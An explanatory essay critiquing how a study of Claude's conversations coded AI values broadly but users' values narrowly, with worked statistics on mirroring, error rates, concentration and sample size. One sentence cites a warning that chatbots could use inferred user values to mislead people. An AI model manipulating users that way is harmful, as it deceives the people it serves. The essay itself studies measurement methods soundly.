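# Comparing AI and human values in dialogue when the two sides are coded by different rules

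## How values are read from a conversation

People ask AI assistants many questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to take a new job or how to settle a quarrel with a friend. Any reply has to favour some considerations over others, and researchers call the favoured ones the values that the AI expresses. To learn which values an assistant expresses in ordinary use, they collect transcripts of real conversations and list the values they find in the AI's messages and in the user's. A natural next step is to ask whether the AI repeats the user's values or brings in others, and which of the two expresses more values.

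A comparison of AI and human values depends on how each list of values was compiled. In *Values in the Wild*, the first large study of this kind, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used different rules for the two lists. They analysed several hundred thousand conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant. They looked for Claude's values in both its words and its behaviour, but counted only the values that users stated outright.

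### Coders and coding rules

The method is a form of content analysis, which social scientists practised long before AI. Someone reads a body of text, such as newspapers, speeches or interview transcripts, and labels it so that others can count and compare what is there. This labelling is called coding. The coder is the person or, increasingly, the language model that does it, and the coding rule is the instruction that defines what counts.

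Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give an example of how much a score can depend on the coding rule. A scripted chatbot asks students to set study goals, and the coder scores how specific each goal is, from 0 to 2. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. Preparing for this week's Friday tutorial by reading all the materials scores 1, because "the materials" is still vague. Naming the five assigned articles scores 2. Many sensible readers would have given the second goal full marks, but four expert annotators using the rule reached an agreement score above 0.85 in a pilot study. Fang and colleagues expected a language model to do about as well, since the rubric was clear and the cues were in the text.

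When a language model does the coding, the coding rule becomes part of the prompt. Fang and colleagues treat such models as powerful but imperfect measuring instruments, and warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can change the labels.

Current models are good at this work. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 of them on interpretive coding and found that the best low-cost ones matched the reference labels roughly 97–99% of the time, for a few dollars per 50,000 posts. Haman took the reference labels from three stronger models and assigned one only where all three agreed, so the figure probably reflects accuracy on fairly clear cases more than on contested ones. When comparing two speakers, though, different coding rules are a bigger concern than the coder's skill. Even a coder who follows instructions perfectly will produce two lists that measure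 different things if given one rule for the AI and another for the human.

### Stated and unstated values

Content analysts distinguish manifest from latent content. Manifest content consists of the "apparent and readily observable elements" of a communication, according to *Content Analysis*, a University of Connecticut teaching guide. Latent content is what a reader has to infer. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to code latent content at all. *Reading Between the Lines* (Murphy and Rodriguez Manzanares, 2005) quotes Bernard Berelson, who argued in 1952 that content analysis should cover "what-is-said" and not motives.

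Their own study illustrates what coders can miss under that restriction. Ten students discussed online how to get parents more involved in schools. Murphy and Rodriguez Manzanares coded the transcripts for manifest content, then interviewed each student for about an hour on what they had been trying to do. One student's final message thanked the group and praised teamwork. In her interview, she said she had also meant it as a bit of a critique of the faculty but hadn't wanted to be blatant. A coder limited to manifest content would miss the criticism. A coder allowed to infer intent might catch it, but might also see criticism in messages meant only as thanks. Interviews can establish what ten students meant, but they aren't possible with hundreds of thousands of anonymous chatbot users, so the coder has only the transcript.

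Values in a conversation can be explicit or implicit. A value is explicit when the speaker states it directly as a belief, preference or intention. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user planning a family reunion says that it should strengthen family bonds, and the coder records "family bonds". A value is implicit when the coder infers it from choices, framing or behaviour. For example, an AI that presents several sides of a controversy without comment implicitly expresses "fairness". If it added that it was doing so because balanced information matters, the value would be explicit.

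Under mixed rules, the coder records both explicit and implicit values for the AI but only explicit values for the human. Under matched rules, the coder applies the same instruction to both speakers. With mixed rules, what a speaker chooses to bring up can therefore be used to infer a value only if the speaker is the AI. In the reunion example, the user is choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground and alludes to the difference in cost, but the coder must not infer that the user values "economic inclusivity". When an AI responds to a complaint about an ill-fitting job by suggesting reshaping the role, the coder may record "personal agency", even if the AI never mentions agency.

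Huang and colleagues restricted the human side for the sake of privacy. Inferring users' unstated values is quite possible. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month, then asked a model to predict from the chats how each person would answer a 57-item questionnaire about values. The predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, with some consistent errors: the model overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated tradition. So there is something for a coder to find on the human side beyond what users declare, though the coder will get some of it wrong. (The privacy concern isn't idle either. Yun and colleagues warn of chatbots that could use this kind of understanding to mislead people.)

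*Claude's values across models and languages*, a successor study Anthropic published in July 2026, reports following the same process for users' values as for Claude's, but the coding rules for the two could still differ.

### Terms for comparing the two sides

Mirroring occurs when the coder records the same value for both the human and the AI. For example, a user asks for frank criticism, the AI gives it, and the coder records "honesty" for both. An AI-introduced value is one that the coder records for the AI but not for the human. If a user wants a catchy advertisement for a ladder and the AI adds a safety warning, the coder records "safety" for the AI alone. The word "introduced" can mislead, because the user may have cared about safety all along without saying so, and Huang and colleagues note that their method does not capture which speaker expressed a value first.

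The codes from many conversations can be combined into rates. Suppose users express honesty in 200 conversations, and the coder records honesty for the AI in 80 of them. The mirroring rate for honesty is then 40%. This rate is hard to interpret without the AI's base rate, which is the share of all conversations in which the coder records honesty for the AI. The mirroring rate divided by the base rate is the lift. If the base rate is 10%, the lift is 4, meaning the coder records honesty for the AI four times as often when the user has expressed it as across all conversations. A lift of 1 would mean no association.

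Two further terms describe the coder's errors. Sensitivity is the probability that the coder records a value when it is present. If 100 users care about thrift and the coder records it for 30 of them, sensitivity is 0.3. Specificity is the probability that the coder leaves a value out when it is absent. If 100 other users don't care about thrift and the coder leaves it out for 95 of them, specificity is 0.95. An explicit-only rule probably lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, because the coder misses people who show thrift without mentioning it but also makes fewer wild guesses.

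A lot hangs on the word "present", however. If the target is stated values, a coder with an explicit-only rule can be close to perfect. If the target is whatever considerations guided the speaker, which is roughly how Huang and colleagues define an AI value, the same coder with the same rule misses a good deal. Mixed rules therefore tend to give the two speakers different sensitivities, and equal scores need not mean equal values. (Psychometricians would say that the comparison lacks measurement invariance, the property that the same underlying level produces the same expected score in every group.)

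### One conversation under two rules

Huang and colleagues published two short transcripts with all their codes. Both come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the AI in them is not Claude, but Huang and colleagues coded them with the same prompts they used on Claude's conversations.

In one conversation, a user pastes in the title of a shop listing for strings of plastic chili peppers, says it is too long and asks for something more concise. The AI returns a shorter title. The user then pastes in a title for imitation pudding cakes, complains that it is too long and hard to read, and asks for one with fewer words, no duplicates and no numbers that is also friendly to search engines if possible. The AI returns "Artificial Fruit Cream Pudding Cake Mousse Cup Ornaments". The AI writes nothing else except an opening greeting and an offer to assist.

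The coder counted only explicit values for the user and recorded "clarity, conciseness, efficiency". For the AI, the coder also counted implicit values and recorded "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence". Under these mixed rules the conversation shows a lot of mirroring, because two of the user's three values also appear on the AI's list. But Huang and colleagues also coded the AI for explicit values only, and the result was "none". When both sides are coded for explicit values only, there is no mirroring, and the user has three values to the AI's none, whereas under the mixed rules the AI had more, with four to the user's three.

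The two explicit-only rules don't match exactly, because the AI's version also leaves out conduct that anyone would expect of an assistant, such as politeness, unless the AI particularly stresses it. That could explain the loss of "helpfulness", given the offer to assist, but not the loss of clarity and efficiency, the two values that had been mirrored. A product title states no belief, preference or intention, so any explicit-only rule should find no values in one.

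The labels are also less certain than the counts suggest. The user mentions only length and readability, never efficiency, so a stricter coder might have left out the "efficiency" label, which would have removed one of the two matches. The coder also noted that the AI's responses were concise but labeled its values "efficiency" and "clarity", so "conciseness", the one thing the user plainly asked for and got, counts as a value the AI did not mirror.

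Huang and colleagues published no coding of this user under the broad rule, which would have allowed the other matched comparison. The coder noted that the user showed some interest in optimisation by asking for a title friendly to search engines, but listed no such value for the user. The AI received "practical competence" for handling the same request. Under the broad rule, the user might well have received a similar label, and the AI would then have had one fewer introduced value.

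In this exchange, the user says what they want and the AI does it. A rule that counts only statements is almost certain to find values on the user's side, but it finds none on the AI's, even though the AI did what the user asked. The matched explicit rule is therefore not necessarily more accurate than the mixed rules.

In the other transcript, by contrast, a user demands proof that foreign-exchange trading is *haram*, forbidden in Islam. The AI sets out the differing views of Islamic scholars and suggests consulting a scholar. When the user insists, the AI again declines to take a side.

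| | Product titles | Foreign-exchange trading |
|---|---|---|
| Human, explicit only | clarity, conciseness, efficiency | religious conviction, Islamic law adherence |
| AI, explicit and implicit | helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence | epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise |
| AI, explicit only | none | epistemic humility, deference to expertise |
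| Mirrored values, mixed rules | 2 | 0 |
| Mirrored values, matched explicit rules | 0 | 0 |
| AI-introduced values, mixed rules | 2 | 4 |
| AI-introduced values, matched explicit rules | 0 | 2 |

In the foreign-exchange conversation, no label appears on both sides under either rule, so the finding that the AI did not mirror the user holds whichever rule the coder follows. The number of values the AI introduced still falls by half when the rule changes. In the product-title conversation, the AI mirrored most of the user's values under mixed rules but not under matched explicit ones. General claims about AI and human values combine results from many such conversations, so each claim should be checked to see whether it still holds when the rule changes.

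## The rules and results of "Values in the Wild"

### The sample

Huang and colleagues began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations that people on free and Pro accounts had with Claude between 18 and 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the model in 91% of them. Many of the conversations called for no value judgment, so a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated each one on a four-level scale for how much subjective judgment the task required of the assistant. The lowest level includes requests such as the chemical formula for photosynthesis, and the highest includes questions such as whether the user would be happier on a rural homestead or in their city tech job. Huang and colleagues kept the conversations in the upper two levels, which came to 308,210, or 44% of the sample.

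The filter depends only on what the assistant has to do. A request for a two-week Italian itinerary passes it even if the user says nothing about what matters to them. So nearly every conversation in the sample requires the AI to make a judgment, but many may give the user no reason to express a value. This selection could explain part of the gap between the AI's value counts and the users', and that part would remain even if both sides were coded by the same rules.

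No person read the sampled conversations. Claude models extracted the labels and left out private information, and Huang and colleagues then dropped any label that occurred in only one or a few conversations. The resulting aggregate counts let them cross-tabulate only two features at a time, such as human values and AI values. Studying how mirroring varied with the AI's attitude to the user required a third feature, so they drew a second sample of 1.5 million conversations from 27 February to 6 March, of which 641,900 passed the filter. The mirroring rates below come from this second sample, unlike the other results.

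### The four prompts

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the value coding, using four prompts. Each contained the whole transcript, and each time the coder wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before answering. For three of the prompts the answer was a list of values, at one to four words apiece, or "none". The coder made up its own labels. (In the July 2026 successor study, Anthropic instead had Claude mark each of 339 set values as present or absent.)

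**AI values.** The coder's task was to identify the values that the assistant's messages "actively express or demonstrate". Huang and colleagues told it where to look:

- places where the AI endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them
- values the AI promotes or demonstrates through its own choices and framing, especially where it has discretion
- considerations the AI adds beyond what the user mentioned
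- what the AI's choices imply when it reframes or redirects a request

The AI doesn't have to state a value for it to count, and values in text it writes on request can count too. The people who checked the coding were unsure how to code an AI that composes a prayer for a user. Huang and colleagues concluded that "religious devotion" fits their definition of an AI value because it guides what goes into the prayer, even if it's doubtful that Claude holds that value.

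The prompt for human values opens with the same phrase, "actively express or demonstrate", applied to the user, and restricts the coder to explicit values. Asking for technical help or factual information doesn't count unless the user makes a value judgment, and neither does sharing value-laden text for editing that the user didn't write.

The opening phrase and the restriction conflict, since people can demonstrate a value without stating it. The coder seems to have applied a rule somewhere between the two. In the foreign-exchange conversation, it reasoned that the user "appears to hold strong religious convictions" and seems to value religious authority, citing the user's request for something trustworthy. This is a mild inference. In practice the human rule was probably a little looser than "stated only", which would make the mismatch between the two rules somewhat smaller than the wording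 suggests.

**AI response type.** The coder picked one of seven labels for how the AI responded to the user's values: strong support, mild support, neutral acknowledgment, reframing, mild resistance, strong resistance, or no values. Before choosing, it had to consider what values the user "expresses or strongly implies", so it could count values the user never stated.

**Stated AI values.** The fourth prompt adapts the human-values prompt to the AI. The coder again looks only for explicit values. It ignores routine politeness, technical help, and text that is only as value-laden as the user's instructions require, so the prayer would probably no longer count. This is the closest the study comes to using the same rule for both sides, but Huang and colleagues didn't compare the results with the human ones. They used the prompt to find out when Claude states its values, which it does more often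 when it resists or reframes what the user wants than when it supports the user.

### The headline results

| | AI values | Human values |
|---|---|---|
| Average mentions per conversation | 4.0 | 1.48 |
| Conversations with no value | 1.4% | 54.9% |
| Distinct values | 3,307 | 2,483 |
| Most common value | helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) | authenticity (3.8%) |

"Values in the Wild" records 2.7 times as many values for Claude as for the people it talks to. Huang and colleagues write that this asymmetry "makes sense" because the rules for coding the two sides differ, and they don't conclude that Claude actually expresses that many more values.

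That acknowledgement is one sentence long and covers only how often values appear. Huang and colleagues don't include it in their list of limitations at the end. They also don't repeat it a page later, when they contrast Claude's concentration on a few service values with the greater variety of human values and attribute the difference to the AI's consistent role as an assistant. Their summary on Anthropic's website doesn't mention that the two sides were coded by different rules, though it does warn that Claude also did the coding and might be biased towards finding behaviour close to its own principles.

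Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It acknowledged them neutrally in 9.6%, reframed them in 6.6%, mildly resisted them in 2.4% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. The remaining 35.7% had no user values to respond to. These are shares of all conversations, although Huang and colleagues introduce them as describing what happened "when human values were present". Among only the conversations with user values, Claude supported those values about 66% of the time and resisted them about 8% of the time.

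Mirroring was most common when Claude was supportive. Where the user displayed a value, the same label appeared on the AI's side in 20.1% of supportive conversations (for both strong and mild support), 15.3% of those with reframing, 9.2% of those with mild resistance and 1.2% of those with strong resistance. This decline is unsurprising, since the definition of strong resistance includes actively promoting opposing values, and an AI that does so is unlikely to receive the user's label. The intermediate categories are more informative, because Claude repeated the user's values nearly as often when reframing as when supporting. Huang and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that it can affirm a value while adding a new perspective.

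The same table gives a mirroring rate of 0.0% for neutral acknowledgment, which looks wrong. If neutral replies were about as common in the second sample as in the first, that would mean some 60,000 conversations with practically no shared label. Users who want accuracy or clear communication tend to get neutral replies, and it's hard to believe that Claude never showed accuracy in return. The figure seems more likely to be an artefact of how the tool aggregates its data, but Huang and colleagues don't comment on it.

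### Two counts of the same users

Using the human-values prompt, the coding model found no values in 54.9% of the 308,210 conversations, so it found at least one in 45.1%. Using the response-type prompt, the same model found user values in 64.3% of the same conversations. The difference is 19.2 percentage points, which means that in at least about 59,000 conversations the model identified a user value under the response-type prompt but recorded none on the main list of human values. These are at least about three in ten of the conversations where the response-type coding found a user value.

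The likeliest explanation is the two words "strongly implies". There are other differences between the prompts, though, and some of them could matter:

- Any refusal counts as strong resistance, even if the user expressed no value at all. This can account for very little of the gap, because strong resistance makes up only 3.0% of conversations.
- Six of the seven response types presuppose that the user has values, which may encourage the coder to find some.
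- "No values" also covers purely technical exchanges, including perhaps some in which the user did state a preference. This would make the 64.3% too low.
- The privacy step deleted rare labels. If a user's only values had rare labels, the conversation may have ended up among those with none, which would make the 45.1% too low.

None of these looks large enough to replace the wording as the main cause, but the published counts can't separate them.

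Applying the same broad AI-values prompt to users would probably find values in more conversations than even the higher figure of 64.3%. That prompt requires only that a value be demonstrated through choices and framing, which is less obvious than a value the user "strongly implies". How many more conversations it would find is unknown. The response-type coding doesn't help with the other results, because it records only how the AI responded and not which values the user had.

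The version that Huang and colleagues published at COLM 2025, a conference on language modelling, keeps both figures without reconciling them. The prompts, samples, headline results, mirroring rates and validation are also the same as in the April preprint. The main changes shorten the main text. The table of the most common values now has five entries a side instead of ten, and the details of the statistical method have moved to an appendix. The wording about the gap in prevalence has also changed from "makes sense" to "expected".

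### Whether the reasons justify the design

Huang and colleagues coded users' values narrowly to respect their privacy. They coded the AI's values broadly because they thought its behaviour represented its everyday working values better than its declarations did.

The privacy argument is serious. A coder that infers users' unstated values will sometimes guess at their religion, politics or sexuality, and the users never agreed to this. Researchers can publish labels that describe a product much more freely than labels that describe its customers. Still, the response-type prompt already required the coder to consider what users strongly imply, although the resulting labels, such as "reframing", don't reveal what the user believes. Privacy is therefore a good reason not to record individual inferred values for users, but a weaker reason not to count how often users imply any value at all. It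 also has no bearing on how to code the AI. Huang and colleagues could have protected users just as well while comparing users' stated values with Claude's stated values, and they had already coded both.

For the AI's side, *Values in the Wild* appeals to the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. Decent evidence supports this approach for language models. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares two models' stated rankings of values with the rankings implied by their choices in risky dilemmas. The two rankings were slightly negatively correlated, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first when choosing. The choices were also more consistent across contexts than the direct answers were across rewordings of the question.

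That study is about answers to a direct question, which aren't quite the same as values an AI mentions unprompted while helping someone, but Huang and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. In conversations without user values, which are mostly routine, the stated-values prompt found an AI value 36.9% of the time and the broad prompt 98.1% of the time. A study that counted only stated values would miss most of the values Claude shows in routine conversations.

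If behaviour is better evidence of Claude's values than what Claude says about them, the same is probably true of its users. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated study by a different Huang, tested people and models in the same way. It turned 3,000 Reddit posts seeking advice into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. Nine language models answered every question and a tenth answered a random 10% of them, while 47 American participants answered about 110 each. The models and the people also filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Each figure rests on only ten values, so the difference between them means little, and picking an option in a quiz is a limited form of behaviour.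 Still, the results give no sign that stated values are a good guide to people's choices but a poor guide to models' choices.

Huang and colleagues only hint at a better defence of the asymmetry when they describe the AI as making choices in "an open response space". A transcript contains everything the AI did in that conversation, but the user has a life outside it and has typed perhaps two sentences. Someone who asks for a cheaper hotel may value thrift, or may be keeping to an employer's budget. Inferring values from so little text would produce many errors, and a cautious researcher might prefer to leave those values out.

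This is a fair argument for treating the human labels as a minimum, but that minimum still isn't comparable with a full count for the AI. Whether the design is justified therefore depends on its purpose. The broad rule is a sensible choice for cataloguing Claude's values, whether to see which ones come up in relationship advice or to compare one Claude model with another, and it is the same on both sides of each comparison. (Differences in how people use the models can still distort comparisons between models.) The narrow rule is fine for listing what users openly say they care about. Neither use justifies comparing the human list with the AI list to decide who expresses more values, whose values are more varied, or which values the AI brought in by itself.

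### The validation

Huang and colleagues had six annotators check some of the coder's work. Because nobody was to read the conversations sampled for the study, the annotators worked with 80 others that users had submitted as feedback for research purposes. These may well differ from ordinary conversations. The annotators thought of the values they would have listed, then judged whether the coder's list covered them well and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little.

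The reviewers approved the coding of AI values in 98.8% of cases (±3.3 points), and the figure for stated AI values was the same. The approval rate was 93.8% (±5.6) for human values and 90.0% (±6.7) for response type. Out of 80 conversations, these percentages correspond to 79, 75 and 72 approvals. The study's introduction gives the 98.8% figure right after the counts of AI and human values, so a reader could easily take it to cover both. The difference between one rejection and five is too small to show that the coding of human values was worse.

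The annotators' task was closer to proofreading than to independent coding, and people who see a plausible answer tend to accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this by having 410 annotators match themes to excerpts from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others worked alone. Those who saw the suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident in their answers, but worked no faster. When the researchers scored the model against the labels it had helped to produce, it appeared to perform significantly better.

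Huang and colleagues told their annotators to come up with their own values, which may have protected them somewhat if they did so before looking at the coder's list. But as far as the published procedure shows, the annotators didn't write their own lists for comparison, and the study didn't test inter-rater reliability. In such a test, two or more people judge the same conversations separately, and the researcher measures how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. Without one, it's impossible to tell whether the 98.8% reflects the quality of the coding or the leniency of whoever checked it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and report that annotators had trouble telling standard helpfulness from exceptional helpfulness, and mild support from strong.

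Even flawless validation, with thousands of conversations and near-perfect agreement among the annotators, wouldn't show that the AI and human results are comparable, because annotators judge each side's labels by that side's rule. In the family reunion example, the AI might recommend the cheaper campground so that everyone can afford to come. For the user, the coder lists only "family bonds", and an annotator approves because the user stated nothing else. For the AI, the coder lists "family bonds" and "economic inclusivity", and an annotator approves because the recommendation demonstrates both. Agreement is 100% on each side, but the comparison now treats "economic inclusivity" as a value the AI introduced, when the user may have had it in mind from the start.

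Checking each value list against its own rule doesn't show whether the two lists are comparable. If one shop records only cash sales and another records all sales, an auditor could find both sets of books accurate, but nobody could use them to tell which shop sold more. To find out whether the value lists are comparable, annotators would have to judge both speakers under one rule, which they did not do in Huang and colleagues' validation.

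## What the rules do to counts and diversity

Epidemiologists have a standard formula for how many people will test positive for a disease when the test is sometimes wrong. The formula also applies to a coder looking for values, and it shows how two speakers with the same values can get very different counts.

### From true rates to counts

The coder records a value in two kinds of conversation: those where the value is present and the coder catches it, and those where it is absent and the coder records it anyway. Adding the two gives the observed rate:

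observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose thrift guides both the AI and the user in 60% of conversations about travel. The coder applies a broad rule to the AI and an explicit-only rule to the user. The error rates here are invented, but they differ in the expected direction.

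| | AI, broad rule | User, explicit-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Present and recorded | 57% | 30% |
| Absent but recorded | 4% | 0.8% |
| Observed rate | 61% | 31% |

Thrift appears to guide the AI twice as often as the user. Nearly all of the difference comes from sensitivity, because the coder misses half of the thrifty users. The coding can even reverse the order. If thrift guided the AI in 40% of conversations and users in 70%, the observed rates would be 44% for the AI and 36% for users.

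Comparisons within one side are safer. If the coder makes errors at the same rates for two groups of users, the group with the higher true rate also gets the higher measured rate, as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The measured difference is smaller than the true one, though. With the error rates in the table, a true difference of ten points would show up as 4.8 points.

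Matched rules don't guarantee equal error rates, however. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measured the grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the grader scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. On maths questions, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but the raw grades showed a gap of 4.6 points in favour of the less accurate model.

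*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a researcher who knows the error rates can solve the formula for the true rate. Huang and colleagues published how often annotators approved the coder's lists, which is neither sensitivity nor specificity, but their data allow a rougher check.

### The gap under nearly matched rules

When the two sides are coded by different rules, 98.6% of conversations contain an AI value and 45.1% contain a human one. The natural test is to replace the 98.6% with the share of conversations in which Claude states a value. Huang and colleagues report that share for each way Claude responded to the user's values, but not for the whole sample.

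| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of conversations | Claude states a value |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 59.2% |
| Mild support | 14.6% | 56.9% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 35.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 84.1% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 74.2% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 91.4% |
| No user values | 35.7% | 36.9% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives an average of 51.6%. The weights add up to 100.1% because of rounding, which makes no real difference. This average is calculated from the published figures, and Huang and colleagues do not report it.

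When the coder follows a similar rule for both sides, Claude states a value in about 52% of conversations and users do so in about 45%. The gap falls from 53.5 percentage points to 6.5, a reduction of about 88%.

The 52% also gives a rough idea of how much an explicit-only rule misses. On Claude's side, the narrow prompt found a value in about half as many conversations as the broad one. If the narrow rule missed users' values at a similar rate, users would have values in roughly 86% of conversations. This estimate is speculative, since people may be more or less inclined than Claude to say what they care about. But the narrow rule would not need an unusually high error rate to produce the original gap, even if both speakers had values equally often.

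The two rules don't match exactly, and the differences probably make the remaining gap look too small. The prompt for stated AI values excludes routine politeness and professionalism but the human prompt doesn't, and the coder seems to have applied the human prompt a little loosely. Identical rules might therefore put Claude somewhat above 52% and users somewhat below 45%. Claude's figure would depend mainly on whether the coder counted a routine offer of help as a statement of "helpfulness", and it could rise a lot if so.

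There is some reason to doubt that it would. The human prompt doesn't stop the coder from listing courtesy every time a user writes "please" or "thank you", yet courtesy isn't among the ten most common human values, the tenth of which appears in only 1.0% of conversations. The coder apparently ignored users' routine politeness without being told to.

The average also depends on the mix of conversations. Claude stated values far more often when it resisted the user than when the user had expressed no values. In a separate sample of conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an older and more opinionated model, both strong support and strong resistance were more common. Applying the rates in the table to that sample's mix of responses would give an average of about 57%. The human figure would probably also be higher, because users expressed values in more of those conversations, so the gap could grow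 or shrink.

A similar recalculation isn't possible for the number of values per conversation, where the mixed rules gave 4.0 for Claude and 1.48 for users. Most of that difference comes from conversations in which the coder found no human value. When it did find one, it listed 3.3 human values on average, against 4.1 for Claude in conversations with an AI value. The 2.7-fold difference is thus the product of a 2.2-fold difference in how often the coder found any value and a 1.2-fold difference in how many it listed when it did. The near-match reduces the 2.2 to about 1.1, but its effect on the number listed is unknown.

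### Whether Claude's values are concentrated

According to Huang and colleagues, Claude's values show "extreme concentration" on a handful to do with competence and service, whereas users' values vary more. Claude's most common value, helpfulness, appears in 23.4% of conversations, while the most common human value, authenticity, appears in 3.8%. But this gap nearly disappears when only *stated* AI values are counted, because the most common of those, thoroughness, appears in 4.0%.

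The same thing happens to other values. The table below includes every value on the lists of the most common AI values under both prompts.

| Value | AI, explicit and implicit | AI, stated | Human, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% or less |
| professionalism | 22.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| transparency | 17.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% or less |
| clarity | 16.6% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
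| efficiency | 6.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| authenticity | 6.0% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| accuracy | 5.3% | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Under mixed rules, Claude is ahead on all eight values. When the coder counts only statements, users are ahead on professionalism, efficiency and authenticity. (This assumes that the percentages for stated AI values are shares of conversations, like the others. The original list doesn't specify.)

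Excluding baseline conduct matters more here than it did for the overall gap, because it removes the values that made Claude look concentrated. Professionalism falls to a twenty-fifth of its former level and helpfulness to about a ninth. Thoroughness, transparency and clarity also fall to between a fifth and a third of their former levels, although the prompt doesn't name them as baseline conduct. A coder could read its "etc" as including them, but much of the fall probably happens because assistants are thorough and clear without saying so.

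Comparing 23.4% with 3.8% has another problem. Both are shares of conversations, and a speaker with more values per conversation will tend to have higher shares for all of them, including the most common. Concentration is better measured as a share of mentions, where a mention is one value recorded in one conversation. Huang and colleagues report that Claude's top five values make up nearly 24% of its mentions. They don't give the equivalent for users, but the top five human values add up to 11.6 mentions per 100 conversations out of a total of 148, or about 8%. By this measure, Claude is about three times as concentrated as users. Comparing the top five by conversations instead would make the ratio about eight.

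Huang and colleagues don't report how many values Claude states at a time, and that number determines how much of the threefold difference would remain under a different rule. The five most common stated AI values add up to 15.9 mentions per 100 conversations. If Claude's non-empty lists of stated values averaged two entries, the top five would make up about 15% of mentions. If they were as long as users' lists, the share would be about 9%, close to the human figure. It would stay at the original 24% only if the average non-empty list had barely more than one entry. Claude's stated values are probably only a little more concentrated than users'.

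Some difference in diversity is to be expected under any rule, because Claude is one assistant with one job, and nine-tenths of the sample came from a single model, while the users were a large and varied crowd. The data can't show whether users' values would still look so diverse under the broad rule, because people seldom state what they take for granted. The coder recorded "accuracy" for users in 1.4% of conversations, though surely far more users wanted an accurate answer. Under a broad rule, the coder might record a few such values in a large share of conversations, and users' values would then look concentrated too.

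### Longer turns

Even if the coder applies the same rules to both speakers, with the same error rates, the counts can differ because one speaker writes more. Each additional sentence gives the speaker another chance to express a value and the coder another chance to record one that isn't there. In the foreign-exchange conversation, the AI wrote about 290 words and the user 29.

Suppose each hundred words has a 10% chance of containing a value, whoever writes them. A user who writes 100 words then has a 10% chance of expressing at least one value, while an AI that writes 600 words has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶). This somewhat exaggerates the effect of length because it treats each hundred words as independent, and someone who has raised one value is likely to keep talking about it. Still, if Claude typically writes several times as much as its users, length alone could account for the remaining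 6.5 points. Users might even state values more often per word than Claude does.

In the two transcripts that Huang and colleagues published with their codes, the users wrote about 160 words in total and received five values, while the AI wrote about 310 and received two stated values. Two conversations prove very little, but they do show that length and the coding rule affect the counts separately. In the product-title conversation, the user wrote about 130 words and the AI about two dozen, yet the broad rule gave the AI more values than the user.

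Whether to correct for length depends on the question. A total count is appropriate for measuring how many value judgments people encounter when they use Claude, because a long answer exposes them to more. But a rate per word or per sentence is needed to support the claim that Claude's way of talking is more value-laden than its users'.

### The number of distinct values

Huang and colleagues found 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 distinct human ones. Claude is the more diverse speaker by this measure, while the claim that humans are more diverse relies on a different one. The two measures can give different results because a speaker can express a huge number of distinct values and still use five of them most of the time. The number of distinct values is also a flawed measure because it grows with the number of mentions. The 308,210 conversations contain about 1.23 million AI mentions (4.0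 per conversation) and 0.46 million human ones (1.48 per conversation).

Dividing by mentions doesn't solve the problem, because the larger sample will almost always have fewer distinct values per mention. New values appear quickly at first, then more slowly once the common ones have turned up. Dividing gives 2.7 distinct values per thousand mentions for Claude and 5.4 for users, so users now look twice as diverse.

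Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species, and Gotelli and Colwell warn in *Quantifying biodiversity* that ecologists haven't always appreciated how much sampling effort affects such comparisons. *Using museum specimens to estimate broad-scale species richness* illustrates the effect with two simulated sites that have the same number of species, equally common at both. Collectors find more species at one site only because they gathered more specimens there.

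The usual remedy is rarefaction, which compares the two samples at the same size. For the value lists, a researcher would draw 0.46 million mentions at random from Claude's 1.23 million, count the distinct labels, repeat this many times and average the counts. If the average were still well above the users' 2,483, Claude's labels would be more varied than users' at equal sample size.

Huang and colleagues released the frequencies of individual values, but only after their privacy filter had removed the rarest labels, on which rarefaction depends heavily. A draw of 0.46 million would include about 37% of Claude's mentions. A label with ten mentions has a 99% chance of appearing in such a draw at least once, and a label with five has a 90% chance. Rarefying the published list would therefore leave Claude's total number of distinct labels almost unchanged.

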